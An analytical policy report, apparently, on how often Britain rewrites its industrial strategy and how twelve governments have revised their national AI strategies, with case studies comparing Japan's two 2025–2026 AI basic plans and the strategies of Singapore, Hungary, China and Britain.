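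The priorities in Britain's industrial strategies have lasted longer than the strategies themselves. In 2023 Hunt named five growth sectors: advanced manufacturing, digital industries, green industries, life sciences and the creative industries. Labour's eight sectors include all five, under slightly different names, and add defence, financial services and professional services. Westwood and van Ark, in *Industrial Strategy*, recall that when a colleague asked how Labour's strategy differed from the Conservative version, their first reaction was to ask which Conservative version the colleague meant.

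*Industrial policies* (2025), a study by the Microeconomics Unit of the Competition and Markets Authority, compared British support for industry with that of other rich countries and found that Britain had spent more than its peers on mining, retail, information technology, the arts and hospitality. These overlap only partly with the sectors in the new strategy, which the unit described as "some continuity and some change". Retail appears on none of the recent lists of priority sectors. Wilkes cautions that the OECD spending data include broad tax allowances that any firm can claim, so some of this support did not reflect a choice of sector.

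In the same data, Britain favours tax credits over grants and loans. This may have protected firms from some of the policy changes, since Britain had the fewest reversals of R&D tax policy among the 19 countries Westmore ranked. The unit also found that introducing a tax credit was associated with a productivity effect about ten times that of other measures.

However, its overall results are modest. Across the OECD, an extra 1 per cent of GDP spent on industrial policy raised productivity in the targeted industries by about 0.25 per cent over two years, and their investment rose no faster than elsewhere. The data covered too short a period to test longer-term effects. If the average policy does so little in two years, a government that kept its strategy unchanged for that long would have little to show for it, and a successor could easily scrap it.

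### The parts that lasted

Policy on aerospace and car-making has been unusually steady. The Automotive Council, a forum of carmakers and ministers, dates from Mandelson's time, and Cable set up similar forums for other sectors. Javid promised to keep working with the main sector councils even as he dropped the wider strategy. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which the government and industry set up in 2013 to steer aircraft research, has outlived every strategy from then until 2024. Clark signed sector deals with both industries, the government gave both more support under Hunt, and Labour's plan for advanced manufacturing includes £2.8 billion for R&D programmes.

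The survival of the two councils doesn't prove that they raised investment. Both industries consist of a few large companies, with products that take years to develop, strong lobbies and jobs concentrated in certain towns. Ministers would have good reason to keep supporting such industries even if the councils achieved nothing. A fair test would need a similar industry whose council the government had closed, and no obvious one exists.

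The car industry also shows that a lasting body, in this case the Automotive Council, doesn't guarantee a lasting policy. Clark's mission was for all new cars and vans to be effectively zero-emission by 2040. Johnson's government then set 2030 as the end of new petrol and diesel sales, Sunak moved it back to 2035, and Labour restored 2030. A carmaker designing a model for the 2030s had to plan around three different dates.

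The evidence is better for vaccines. Coyle and Muhtar cite work by the Industrial Strategy Council that traced the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid vaccine back to schemes from several governments. The coalition opened a Catapult centre for cell and gene therapy in 2012, which built up knowledge of the viral vectors the vaccine used. In 2015 the government put £120 million into a vaccine network whose targets included another coronavirus. The 2017 strategy added £66 million for a vaccine manufacturing centre. Each scheme built on earlier ones, although the national strategy kept changing.

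This is one success that the council picked out after the event. The developers have said that in early 2020 they had to piece together money from outside official British sources because earlier investment had been small. The government also ran the vaccine effort through a special taskforce, outside its normal structures.

Britain's offshore wind policy has a longer record. Since 2012 the government has signed "contracts for difference" with power companies, which guarantee them a price for 15 years. The state pays the difference when the market price is lower, and the company pays it back when the market price is higher. Alvis and colleagues credit these contracts, and an older subsidy before them, with making Britain one of the world's leading installers of offshore wind while costs fell sharply. They also call the policy a cautionary case because it did not create a British industry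 making the turbines.

The contracts also show why a stable instrument still needs adjusting. In September 2023 no offshore wind company bid in the yearly auction. Developers said the government had set its maximum price too low after a year of rising costs. Ministers left the contracts in place but raised the maximum price for the next auction, which brought the bidders back. Existing wind farms kept their guaranteed prices throughout.

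### When replacing a strategy made sense

Some of the changes that IPPR counts as churn were improvements. The clearest example came in autumn 2022, when Hunt reversed most of Truss's Growth Plan within weeks of its publication that September. The plan relied on large tax cuts funded by borrowing and had caused turmoil in the government bond market.

The 2017 strategy had faults too. The Industrial Strategy Council, which the government set up to assess it, reported in 2020 that most of the strategy's 142 policies had little or no funding. Of the £45 billion set aside, £37 billion went to housing, transport, digital infrastructure and R&D. The council thought it "very unlikely" that many of the policies were large enough to affect the economy. MPs on the business committee called the strategy "complex and remote" and found that very few local industrial strategies had been finished. They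 blamed short-term funding, uneven local expertise and Whitehall's lack of interest. Burnham's revived local strategies will have the same problems unless he fixes them.

Kwarteng and Badenoch argued that Covid, Brexit, the war in Ukraine and broken supply chains had made the 2017 strategy irrelevant. The business committee accepted in 2021 that the outlook had changed, but noted that many of the long-term problems had not. Evidence it gathered pointed towards updating the strategy instead of replacing it. That seems right, because its faults were too many policies and too little money, and a government could have corrected both while keeping the council, the missions and the name.

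Keeping a bad choice can also be expensive. In the 1970s Britain stuck with the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a nuclear design no other country used, which left its suppliers with no export market. In 1978 the government ordered two more of these reactors, then switched to the type common elsewhere. Coyle and Muhtar count both the design and the reversal as mistakes. An earlier switch would probably have avoided both.

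Wilkes's analysis of the 2025 strategy complicates the arguments of both sides. With the help of AI, his team went through thousands of pages of government documents and found more than 350 separate measures. Most of the significant ones, such as a new nuclear power station, were already under way. Many cost little because they are regulatory reforms, loans or existing funds directed to the chosen sectors. Wilkes doesn't hold this against the government, since the strategy was meant to arrange policies within one framework, but he thinks it may never be possible to show an unambiguous effect on national investment or growth.

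If much of a strategy would have happened anyway, dropping the document does less harm than complaints about churn suggest, as long as the government keeps the measures in it. A stable strategy also brings less benefit, for the same reason. The remaining effect is on expectations, because firms that have seen many strategies abandoned may ignore the next one even if it is good.

Wilkes therefore advises Burnham to wait before cutting the 350 measures. One year is too short to judge them, few of them cost much to keep, and cutting them early could end programmes just as businesses begin to use them. He would add local tools, such as more say over skills and public procurement, and leave the national measures as they are.

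### Why it keeps happening

Ministers have little time in office and much to gain from launching new schemes. Britain had nine business secretaries in 13 years, an average of about 17 months each, shorter than the two years over which the Microeconomics Unit could detect even a small effect. Burnham is the seventh prime minister in ten years, according to Encompass' *Accelerating a reset with industry*. A minister who improves a predecessor's scheme gets little credit, and the results arrive under a successor.

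Britain's constitution makes it easy to replace industrial strategies, because a government with a majority in the Commons can change most policy without a coalition partner or powerful regional governments to slow it down. Coyle and Muhtar describe a top-down style in which ministers and their advisers start policies and consult late. They contrast this with institutions abroad, such as Germany's state investment bank, KfW, which has operated continuously since 1948. Britain founded a Green Investment Bank, sold it without establishing whether it had met its objectives, and in 2021 announced a new UK Infrastructure Bank to finance some of the same things.

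Rivalry between departments adds to the instability. The business ministry ran the 2017 strategy, and MPs heard repeatedly that the Treasury had never fully supported it. The Treasury owned the plan that replaced it. Luke and Critch, in *An end to the policy 'merry-go-round'?*, thought Labour had avoided this problem because the chancellor and the business secretary launched the new strategy together. But delivery still depends on other ministries. By Wilkes's count, the business department's own staff were responsible for only about a third of the actions in the sector plans it sponsored.

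Poor institutional memory and poor evaluation also contribute to the repeated rewriting. Officials change jobs often, and the Industrial Strategy Council found that knowledge of the 2017 strategy was limited to a handful of people in each of about 20 ministries and agencies. Without evaluations, a scheme's cost is visible but its benefits are not, so it looks easy to cut. The Institute for Government proposes requiring departments to name officials responsible for institutional memory and making reorganisation harder.

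The institute found that regional policy and further education have both changed more often than industrial strategy. It counted about 40 new regional programmes and bodies between 1975 and 2015. Technical education attracts little political attention, so ministers can overhaul it without much resistance. Large manufacturers can resist changes, which may be another reason the aerospace and car industries kept their sector bodies.

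### What a statutory council could change

Haldane told MPs that the first Industrial Strategy Council lacked the legal basis that similar bodies had in Britain and abroad. Because no law had created it, a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Labour promised in 2025 to create a permanent council by law, with clear duties and access to government data.

Luke and Critch compare this plan to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. They hope that legal status would make a council's findings harder to ignore and the next government less tempted to abolish it. Ministers would have to pass a law to close the council, and so face delay and debate that they can now avoid. Kydland and Prescott favoured rules that a government can change only slowly for a similar reason.

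Legal protection has limits, because Parliament can repeal any law and a council can't make ministers follow a strategy. The Levelling Up and Regeneration Act 2023 required the government to publish its levelling-up missions and report on them every year. The first statement appeared in January 2024. Labour won the election that July and removed "levelling up" from the department's name within days. The Climate Change Committee, a statutory adviser, has lasted much longer, but in 2021 it gave the government low marks for managing many climate risks.

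A council would probably do most good by keeping evaluations going when ministers change, so the next government could see which schemes worked before deciding what to scrap. It would need to avoid defending the existing strategy, which would give an incoming government a reason to abolish the council. In June 2026 Make UK complained that the strategy still had no statutory footing. The council published its November report under its interim name, as an advisory body, so a minister could apparently still close it as easily as the previous council.

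## How often national AI strategies have been revised

In twelve jurisdictions with well-dated documents, the median gap between versions of a national AI strategy is three and a half years. The gaps range from 15 months to more than five years, and China has kept the same plan since 2017. By comparison, Britain has rewritten its industrial strategy about every two years since 2010, and Japan has rewritten its science plan every five years.

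### What the global counts include

Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with an AI strategy at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025, an average of about nine new countries a year. These totals don't measure how often governments have revised their strategies.

They did find revisions in their search and recorded them as additional strategies. But their published list doesn't date the versions, and they give 95 as the number of strategies in one place and the number of countries in another. Both can't be right if some countries have two versions. The list names 93 countries.

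Faveri and Bhasin analysed 74 English documents, but their list shows only 63 countries with an accessible strategy in English, so about 11 of the documents were probably later versions. That would mean about one government in six had revised its strategy. This rough estimate is unreliable because they report leaving out 11 strategies in other languages but mark 20 on their list. They also list Vietnam as still preparing a strategy, although its government had adopted one in January 2021.

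Radu's *The second generation of national AI strategies* lists eight countries that updated their "strategies or action plans" between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. More than 60 countries had a strategy when Radu wrote, so about one in eight had revised theirs. Singapore is probably on the list because Radu included action plans, since *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) dates its second strategy to 2023. The list omits Germany, France and Canada, which all published updates in those years. Adding them would bring the share close to one in six.

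*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) describes a "second wave" of strategies from 2018 to 2020, with wider aims such as ethics and workforce training. Most of these were first strategies by countries that followed Canada and China, so the term means something different from Radu's "second generation", which consists of revisions.

### Versions and intervals in twelve jurisdictions

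Nine of the jurisdictions in the table are large AI economies or early adopters. The table also includes Hungary, Vietnam and the Philippines because they started later and have fewer resources. The dates are those of the governments' own documents, and the intervals are in years.

| Jurisdiction | Versions | Intervals | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | March 2017, June 2022, June 2026 | 5.3, 4.0 | Refresh, replacement |
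| China | July 2017 | None (9.4 years so far) | – |
| Singapore | November 2019, December 2023 | 4.1 | Refresh |
| Britain | April 2018, September 2021, January 2025 | 3.4, 3.3 | Replacement, replacement |
| United States | February 2019, October 2023, July 2025 | 4.7, 1.8 | Replacement, replacement |
| France | March 2018, November 2021, February 2025 | 3.7, 3.3 | Refresh, refresh |
| Germany | November 2018, December 2020 | 2.1 | Refresh |
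| South Korea | December 2019, September 2024, December 2025 (draft) | 4.8, 1.3 | Replacement, replacement |
| Japan | March 2017, June 2019, April 2022, December 2025 | 2.3, 2.8, 3.7 | Replacement, refresh, replacement |
| Hungary | September 2020, September 2025 | 5.0 | Refresh |
| Vietnam | January 2021, August 2026 | 5.6 | Replacement |
| Philippines | May 2021, July 2024 | 3.2 | Refresh |

The 18 completed intervals have a median of 3.5 years. This leaves out the time that current versions have already lasted, which matters most for China and Germany. The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard way to include unfinished periods, treats each current version as lasting at least until now and gives a median of 3.7 years.

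Some entries are judgement calls. The American versions of 2019 and 2023 are executive orders, and a separate plan for federal AI research came out in 2016, 2019 and 2023. Japan published follow-ups to its 2019 strategy in 2020 and 2021, and Germany's research ministry issued its own action plan in 2023. Counting the Japanese follow-ups and the German plan as versions would lower the median completed interval only to 3.3 years. Any missed version would also make the intervals look longer than they are.

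The choice of countries probably matters more. Eleven of the twelve have revised their strategies, compared with perhaps one in six worldwide, so the median mostly reflects governments that revise. A government picked at random would probably have kept its first strategy for longer, or published it too recently to have revised it.

Of the 18 revisions, ten were replacements and eight were refreshes. The definition of a replacement is applied strictly. Britain's 2021 strategy counts as one because it replaced a deal with the AI industry that had a different name, even though it built on that deal.

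Refreshes and replacements of national AI strategies came at almost the same pace, each after a median of 3.5 years. Governments seem to have left a strategy alone for several years and then either updated or discarded it, although in theory refreshes should be more frequent than replacements.

### Canada, Vietnam and the Philippines

Canada's first strategy was mainly a research programme. The government gave 125 million Canadian dollars to CIFAR, a research organisation, to fund professorships and support three AI institutes. In 2022 it renewed the programme with more money and added support for commercial use and technical standards. The strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", covers the whole economy. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) reports that it looks ten years ahead, although the first version lasted only about five years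 and the second about four.

Vietnam's prime minister approved the country's first AI strategy on 26 January 2021, with goals for 2030. On 28 August 2026 a deputy prime minister signed a decision that replaced it with immediate effect, according to the government news site Báo Chính phủ (*Chiến lược AI mới*, 2026). The new strategy also runs to 2030, with a "vision" to 2045, so the government changed the goals with four years left but kept the deadline.

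Vietnam's aim moved from researching and using AI to transforming the whole country with it. The government now wants AI to make up about 6 per cent of GDP by 2030 and the country to be among the top three in South-East Asia for AI research and development. Officials set targets for inputs, outputs, results and wider impact. That should make the strategy easier to evaluate than a list of ambitions, but the 2021 targets will now lapse before their deadline, when they could have been evaluated.

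The Philippines updated its 2021 roadmap in July 2024. The OECD's catalogue entry, *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), describes five years of consultation, from 2019 to the launch of the second version, during which the government published both roadmaps. The government promised to review the roadmap continuously but set no date, so no one can tell when it has broken that promise. The catalogue entry dates from April 2026, 21 months after the launch. Databases may therefore record revisions late, which can distort counts based on them.

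### What prompted the revisions

Most revisions had more than one cause. The table below sorts the 18 by what seems to have been the main one.

| Main cause | Revisions | Median interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the technology, above all generative AI | Singapore 2023, United States 2023, Philippines 2024, South Korea 2024, Hungary 2025, Japan 2025, Vietnam 2026 | 4.7 |
| Scheduled update or end of a funding period | Germany 2020, France 2021, Canada 2022, Japan 2022, France 2025 | 3.3 |
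| New government or leader | Britain 2025, United States 2025, South Korea 2025, Canada 2026 | 2.5 |
| Move from a narrow programme to a national strategy | Japan 2019, Britain 2021 | 2.8 |

Revision schedules worked best when they were tied to funding. France funded its strategy in phases, and Canada's first grant ran for five years, so both governments had to decide what to do when the funding ended. Germany planned an update for early 2020 but released it that December, after the government raised its AI budget from 3 billion to 5 billion euros in a pandemic recovery package.

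Britain's Labour government, Donald Trump's second administration and Lee Jae-myung's government in South Korea each published an AI plan, or a draft of one, about six months after taking office. Trump had ordered officials to write the American plan within 180 days. Canada took longer, publishing its new strategy 15 months after Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. His party had been in power throughout, and he might have wanted a new strategy mainly because the technology had changed.

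Governments responded less uniformly to generative AI. The table below shows how many months passed between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and each government's next published strategy.

| Jurisdiction | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| United States | 11 |
| Singapore | 13 |
| Philippines | 20 |
| South Korea | 22 |
| Britain | 26 |
| France | 27 |
| Hungary | 34 |
| Japan | 37 |
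| Canada | 43 |
| Vietnam | 45 |

The median lag is just over two years, counting only changes to the strategy document. Several of these governments had responded sooner by other means. Britain, for example, set up a taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023, well before it replaced its strategy. Japan responded through its yearly innovation strategies, so the lag in its AI strategy makes its government look slower than it was.

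Revisions driven by technology came after the longest intervals, but slow responses explain only part of this. Most of these governments had written their previous strategies between 2019 and 2021, so even a prompt response to ChatGPT would have come two or three years later. The governments also delayed. None of the twelve seems to have named in advance an event that would start a review, and each had to decide afterward that the technology had changed enough to justify a revision.

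### Hungary's missed reviews

Hungary published its strategy in September 2020, with goals for 2030, and the government promised to review it every two years. Reviews were due in September 2022 and September 2024, but Ferenczy found that the government had held neither by mid-2025.

Ferenczy was a student in Budapest who worked mainly from public documents and so could have missed an internal review. But the study also included interviews with the president of Hungary's AI Coalition, which had drafted the strategy, and with the chief strategic adviser to the government's AI commissioner. Both would probably have known about such a review.

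The first review would have been well timed, because 18 of the 22 goals that Ferenczy examined had final deadlines before September 2022 and officials could have checked most of the goals at once. They could also have fixed goals that nobody could measure, such as equipping the main national roads by 2025 with "self-driving infrastructure", a term the government had not defined. A second review in 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT, could have addressed language models a year before the government did.

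Ferenczy links Hungary's fragmented implementation of the strategy to reorganisations of its ministries. The government broke up the Ministry of Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the strategy, in 2022, the year of the first review. This probably explains the missed reviews better than a decision to skip them would, because a review clause with no enforcement relies on officials remembering it. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that several American agencies had held the reviews they promised, so the problem isn't unique to Hungary.

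Hungary's government published a renewed AI strategy on 3 September 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The ministry attributed the revision mainly to the spread of large language models and new European Union rules. Trade Magazin's *Hungary’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2025-2030) published* reports that the strategy kept the 2020 objectives and the main targets for 2030, including a million jobs supported by AI, so it is a refresh. Consultation was fairly wide, with 45 experts and 223 contributions, according to HUN-REN's *Hungary’s AI Ecosystem Gains Momentum* (2026).

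The government also promised to review the new strategy every year, although it had twice missed a review due every two years. It created a body that could help it meet this timetable, the Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council, which first met on 15 December 2025. NMHH's *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council adopts a closing declaration* describes the council's two tasks as shaping the strategy and helping to apply EU rules.

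A new Tisza party government took office in 2026 and set up a Ministry of Science and Technology under Zoltán Tanács. Its programme includes a personal AI assistant for every citizen, according to Daily News Hungary. In July it announced a 500-million-euro AI programme and said that Hungary would join the EU's scheme for very large AI computing centres (Gergely, 2026, *A magyar kormány is a mesterséges intelligencia felé fordult*). It is unclear whether the first yearly review, due by September 2026, took place. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Hungary's AI Strategy*, records no evaluation so far.

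A strategy can go unrevised for years even when it schedules regular reviews. In 2020, Hungary's strategy looked like one of the more adaptive ones, with a long horizon and a review every two years. But its text stayed the same for five years, longer than in most of the countries in the table.

### China's long plan and its shorter ones

China's State Council, or cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The 13-year plan had three stages. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The State Council also called for yearly and mid-term assessments, and for adjustments as the technology developed.

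Shorter documents followed. In December 2017 the industry ministry published an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which named the products it wanted companies to develop, such as connected cars, service robots, drones and systems for reading medical scans. The plan had no direct successor, but the government gave AI a prominent place in its national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, and in 2022 six departments issued guidance on finding new uses for it.

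China did not issue a new strategy in response to generative AI either. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, regulators published interim rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumer services, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

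The 2017 goals lasted partly because they were general. The State Council had singled out five lines of research, including swarm intelligence and systems that combine human and machine intelligence. It did not include large language models because they barely existed then. Becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation remained a workable goal whichever kind of AI became important.

This is close to the layered approach that theory supports, but "AI Plus" sets its own targets and extends to 2035, five years past the end of the 2017 plan, so it could count as a new strategy even though it isn't called one. China's interval would then be 8.1 years, still by far the longest in the table.

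China also has advantages that other countries can't easily copy. One party has governed throughout, so no incoming government has wanted to set itself apart by replacing the plan. The national five-year plans let ministries regularly change priorities without revising the AI plan. A democracy would need another way to protect the goals, such as support from more than one party.

### Shorter gaps, and what they leave open

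Revision may be speeding up. Six of the jurisdictions have at least two completed intervals between versions, and in five of them the second was shorter than the first. The interval fell from 4.7 years to 1.8 in the United States and from 4.8 to 1.3 in South Korea, but hardly changed in the United Kingdom. Only Japan's intervals have grown.

Unfinished intervals bias this comparison, though. The six countries exclude any whose second interval will be long, because that interval hasn't ended yet. Germany's has already lasted six years. Elections, whose timing doesn't depend on the pace of AI, also explain the two sharpest falls. A better test will be possible once governments that revised in 2023 and 2024 have either written another version or let several years pass.

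These dates do not show whether revising a strategy more often led to better results, or whether a new version changed any budget or programme. The United States and China have the world's strongest AI industries, but they are at opposite ends of the table. The United States replaced its strategy twice in six and a half years, while China has kept its plan for more than nine. Both had large technology companies and many researchers before they had an AI strategy, so their success is not evidence for either approach.

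## What changes in the text when an AI strategy is rewritten

Publication dates show how often governments revise their AI strategies, but not how much each revision changes. A new version may only add a few pages on a new technology, or it may cancel a goal that companies and officials had planned around. Comparing successive texts shows which happened.

### A test for responsiveness and churn

Howlett and Cashore look at whether successive changes keep moving in the same direction, but judging that takes several versions, and most AI strategies have only two or three. A more practical test is to check whether a new fact about the technology, or about how well the earlier strategy was working, explains each changed passage, and then to find out what happened to any commitments that disappeared. The government may have met them, found that they didn't work, moved them to another document,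 or dropped them without giving a reason.

A change is responsive if a new fact explains it and the government has accounted for what it dropped. A change moves the strategy towards churn if politics is the only visible reason for it and a commitment disappears before anyone can judge it. One revision can contain both kinds of change.

Governments can cite fast-moving technology to justify almost any revision, so the date of a decision matters as much as the stated reason. For example, a party that promised in its election platform to scrap a policy can't credibly claim later that it did so in response to events after the election.

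### Japan's two plans, seven months apart

Japan's Cabinet adopted its first plan under the 2025 AI Act on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026, 203 days later. Counting the July plan as a new version lowers the median interval across the twelve jurisdictions from 3.5 years to 3.4. Japan's intervals had been getting longer, but on this count its latest is the shortest of all.

The table compares the English translations of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) and its successor, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

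| Part of the plan | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | To be "the most AI-friendly country in the world" | The same |
| Principles | Three | The same three, plus "trial, learning and iteration" |
| Policy headings | Four: use AI, create it, make it trustworthy, work alongside it | The same four |
| AI agents | One of several new technologies to introduce | The core of plans for government and industry |
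| Cyberattacks using AI | One risk among many, with the police in the lead | A separate defence package involving twelve ministries and agencies |
| AI Safety Institute | Double the staff immediately | More staff, with no number |
| Personal data law | A bill to come | Rules for enforcing the new act |
| Investment | No total | Projections to 2040, in a footnote |
| AI Act | Issue guidelines under it | Review the act itself |
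| Revision | "In principle annually" | The same |

The July plan keeps the aim, the four headings and the institutions in charge, so it is a refresh. Most of the changes are in the priorities and measures under each heading.

The December plan mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, mostly in lists of things to try. In July the government described agentic AI as a foundation for running whole operations in industry, government and defence, and linked its adoption to national strength. It promised rules for ministries that use agents, and said it would keep examining who is responsible when AI causes harm, taking agents into account.

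The policy on cyberattacks changed more. In December the government named them as a security risk and assigned the police and the communications ministry to improve the response. By July it was worried about AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems, plans an attack and corrects its own mistakes. Under a new package called Project YATA-Shield, officials will use advanced AI to check critical government systems for vulnerabilities and will warn operators of infrastructure such as power and transport. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) connects the revision to rapid innovation, including the launch of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

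In December, ministers promised to give ministry staff access to generative AI promptly. By July, 180,000 employees were using the government's own system, GENAI. Ministers then set harder goals, including adding agents to the system and releasing it as open-source software to help local governments adopt AI.

The goals for the rest of the country stayed vague. The July plan aims for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, but sets no date. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reported that Japan was still far from this goal, with 8.9 per cent of organisations or workers in medicine, care and welfare using generative AI, and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport. The government hopes AI will ease labour shortages in both fields.

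### Which changes followed the technology

The July plan was only partly a reaction to new developments, because the prime minister had ordered it before the first plan took effect. On 19 December 2025, four days before the Cabinet's decision, Sanae Takaichi told the minister in charge to expand the plan by the following summer. The Cabinet Office quotes the order, which covered investment targets, reform of rules and institutions, training and a data strategy. Five working groups then met between 2 February and 30 March.

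This order helps to separate the two kinds of change. Japan would probably have added material on investment, training and data in 2026 however the technology developed. Takaichi did not name agents or cyberattacks, although her list wasn't meant to be complete. The working groups discussed both, but as late as March their conclusions treated cyberattacks mainly as a task for the AI Safety Institute. By June the draft contained a national package on cyberattacks, which is the clearest case of the text changing in response to the technology.

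Some wording had a more political origin. The July plan introduced the goal of "AI Sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to choose and run AI without depending too much on one country or company. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May, has the same phrase in a chapter heading, but a working group had already used it by April. The December plan had already expressed the idea without the label, in passages on Japan's autonomy and on not relying solely on other countries.

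The promise to hold an international AI summit in Japan also came from politics. In December, Takaichi ordered officials to work on one (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*). The first plan didn't include the promise, and the yearly revision gave ministers an early chance to add it.

Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported that the government hoped to include an investment target in a road map the next summer. The July plan instead has a footnote citing another council's projections, which are easier to fall short of than a target because nobody has promised to meet them. The council projects public and private investment by fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen for AI specialised by industry, 10.5 trillion for AI that controls machines, and 68 trillion for semiconductors.

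### What Japan dropped, and what speed cost

The most important omission concerns the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for the government. In December ministers promised to double its staff immediately, and cited Britain's institute, with about 200 people, as a benchmark. In July they promised to recruit more technical experts but gave no number and didn't say whether the staff had doubled. They may have met the target, but a reader of the July plan alone would not know there had been one.

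A yearly rewrite makes this kind of loss more likely, because officials have a new chance each year to leave out an awkward commitment. They could prevent it by publishing the status of each promise in the previous plan.

The speed of the revision also left little time for consultation. The government released the draft on Friday 19 June, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). Four days later, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in its comment to the Cabinet Office that the public had less than a week to respond. It asked for about a month, and noted that the government had also rushed an earlier consultation on AI guidelines. It did not object to frequent revision, and agreed that the plan should change with the technology. It was more worried that companies would hold back if they kept having to adapt to new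 rules, and that separate guidelines from each ministry would add to their costs.

The consultation can't have left much time for changes, since the government's AI headquarters approved the plan on 10 July, and little seems to have changed. The federation had asked officials to move their definitions of five types of AI worker into the main text if they mattered, or to simplify them if they didn't, but the full definitions stayed in a footnote.

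### The clause that sets a yearly revision

Both plans contain the same review clause, word for word in the English translation. The government will review and revise the plan "as needed, in principle annually", because the technology and its uses are changing fast, and will consult a panel of experts each time.

The Japanese text is firmer than the English. In the draft that the AI headquarters discussed on 19 December, published by the Cabinet Office, the government says it will change the plan as needed and, for the time being, every year. This commits the government to a new text even if little has happened, which could produce changes for their own sake, while the English allows a review to end with no revision. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) is closer to the Japanese, with updates "annually for the foreseeable future".

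Japan's science plans follow a five-year interval only by long-standing habit. The AI plan's interval is set in writing, and the government has so far met it once, five months early.

In March 2026 the government promised AI five years of support in the seventh science plan, and in July it changed its AI priorities. Running the two plans together could work well if the science plan protects the funding while the AI plan adjusts how officials use it. The government promises in both AI plans to coordinate with the science plan, but it doesn't say which plan should prevail if the two conflict. By the end of July, a laboratory that began a five-year project on general language models in April might reasonably wonder whether specialised industrial AI had become the safer choice.

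In December and again in July, the government promised benchmarks to monitor progress. In late October, about ten months after the first promise, the expert panel was still setting up a working group to develop indicators. Officials may therefore update the next version to reflect current technology while still knowing little about which measures worked.

The July plan led to action on the law. In 2025 Japan had relied mainly on voluntary measures by companies. On 10 July Takaichi said that the government should be able to evaluate advanced models and would review the AI Act, according to the prime minister's office. Under an outline that an official working group presented on 18 November, providers of AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The rules would also cover foreign companies, and penalties would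 apply only to companies that failed to report or to obey an order (日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026)).

Some of the larger goals may now come from outside the AI plan. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the government will use its revised security documents to set the goal of becoming the leading AI nation after the U.S. and China, which is more competitive than the goal of being AI-friendly. In October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, asked ministers for an interim summary of wider AI reforms by the end of the year, with revisions to related plans to follow (the prime minister's office). If the AI plan is one of them, its third version could also come early.

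### Singapore gave up its dated milestones

Singapore's two AI strategies came four years apart, under the same prime minister and ruling party, so a change of government can't explain the differences. In 2019 the government built its strategy around five national projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. Each had dated milestones up to 2030.

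In December 2023, Singapore replaced the five projects in its AI strategy with a broader programme of 15 actions for the next three to five years, covering areas such as research, training, computing power and regulation. Officials described this as a move from projects to systems. They also said AI had gone from an opportunity to a necessity, and cited the rapid progress of generative AI. Because generative AI can write, translate and program, it is useful in almost every ministry, which makes five separate projects look too narrow.

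Ferenczy, comparing Singapore's strategies with Hungary's, noted that Singapore's dated milestones had gone. Some of the 2019 projects continued as ordinary government work after the strategy dropped them, but anyone checking whether Singapore had met its 2025 milestones could no longer find them in the current strategy.

The new version does set a measurable goal of tripling the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, but it gives no date for reaching it. Officials may have avoided promising particular applications for 2030 because they couldn't predict what AI would be able to do by then. That is a good reason to set fewer dates for applications, but a weaker reason to leave the practitioner goal undated, since the government can plan training some years ahead.

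### Britain cancelled computers and then ordered more

The Johnson government called its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It had three aims: investing in the long-term needs of AI, spreading its benefits across industries and regions, and governing it well. Officials listed actions for the following three, six and twelve months, so the detailed plans covered little more than a year.

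Its successor, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, came after a change of government. Within weeks of the July 2024 election, Labour's technology secretary asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write it. Clifford had worked for the Conservative government, preparing its 2023 summit on AI safety. The government accepted the plan's 50 recommendations, a few only in part.

Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy and Matt Clifford's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan cover much of the same ground, including skills, data, computing power and the use of AI in public services. The largest change was in computing power. The 2021 strategy promised to assess how much Britain needed. The 2025 plan recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, and creating "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity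 more easily. This change followed a large increase, over those three years, in the computing power that advanced models needed.

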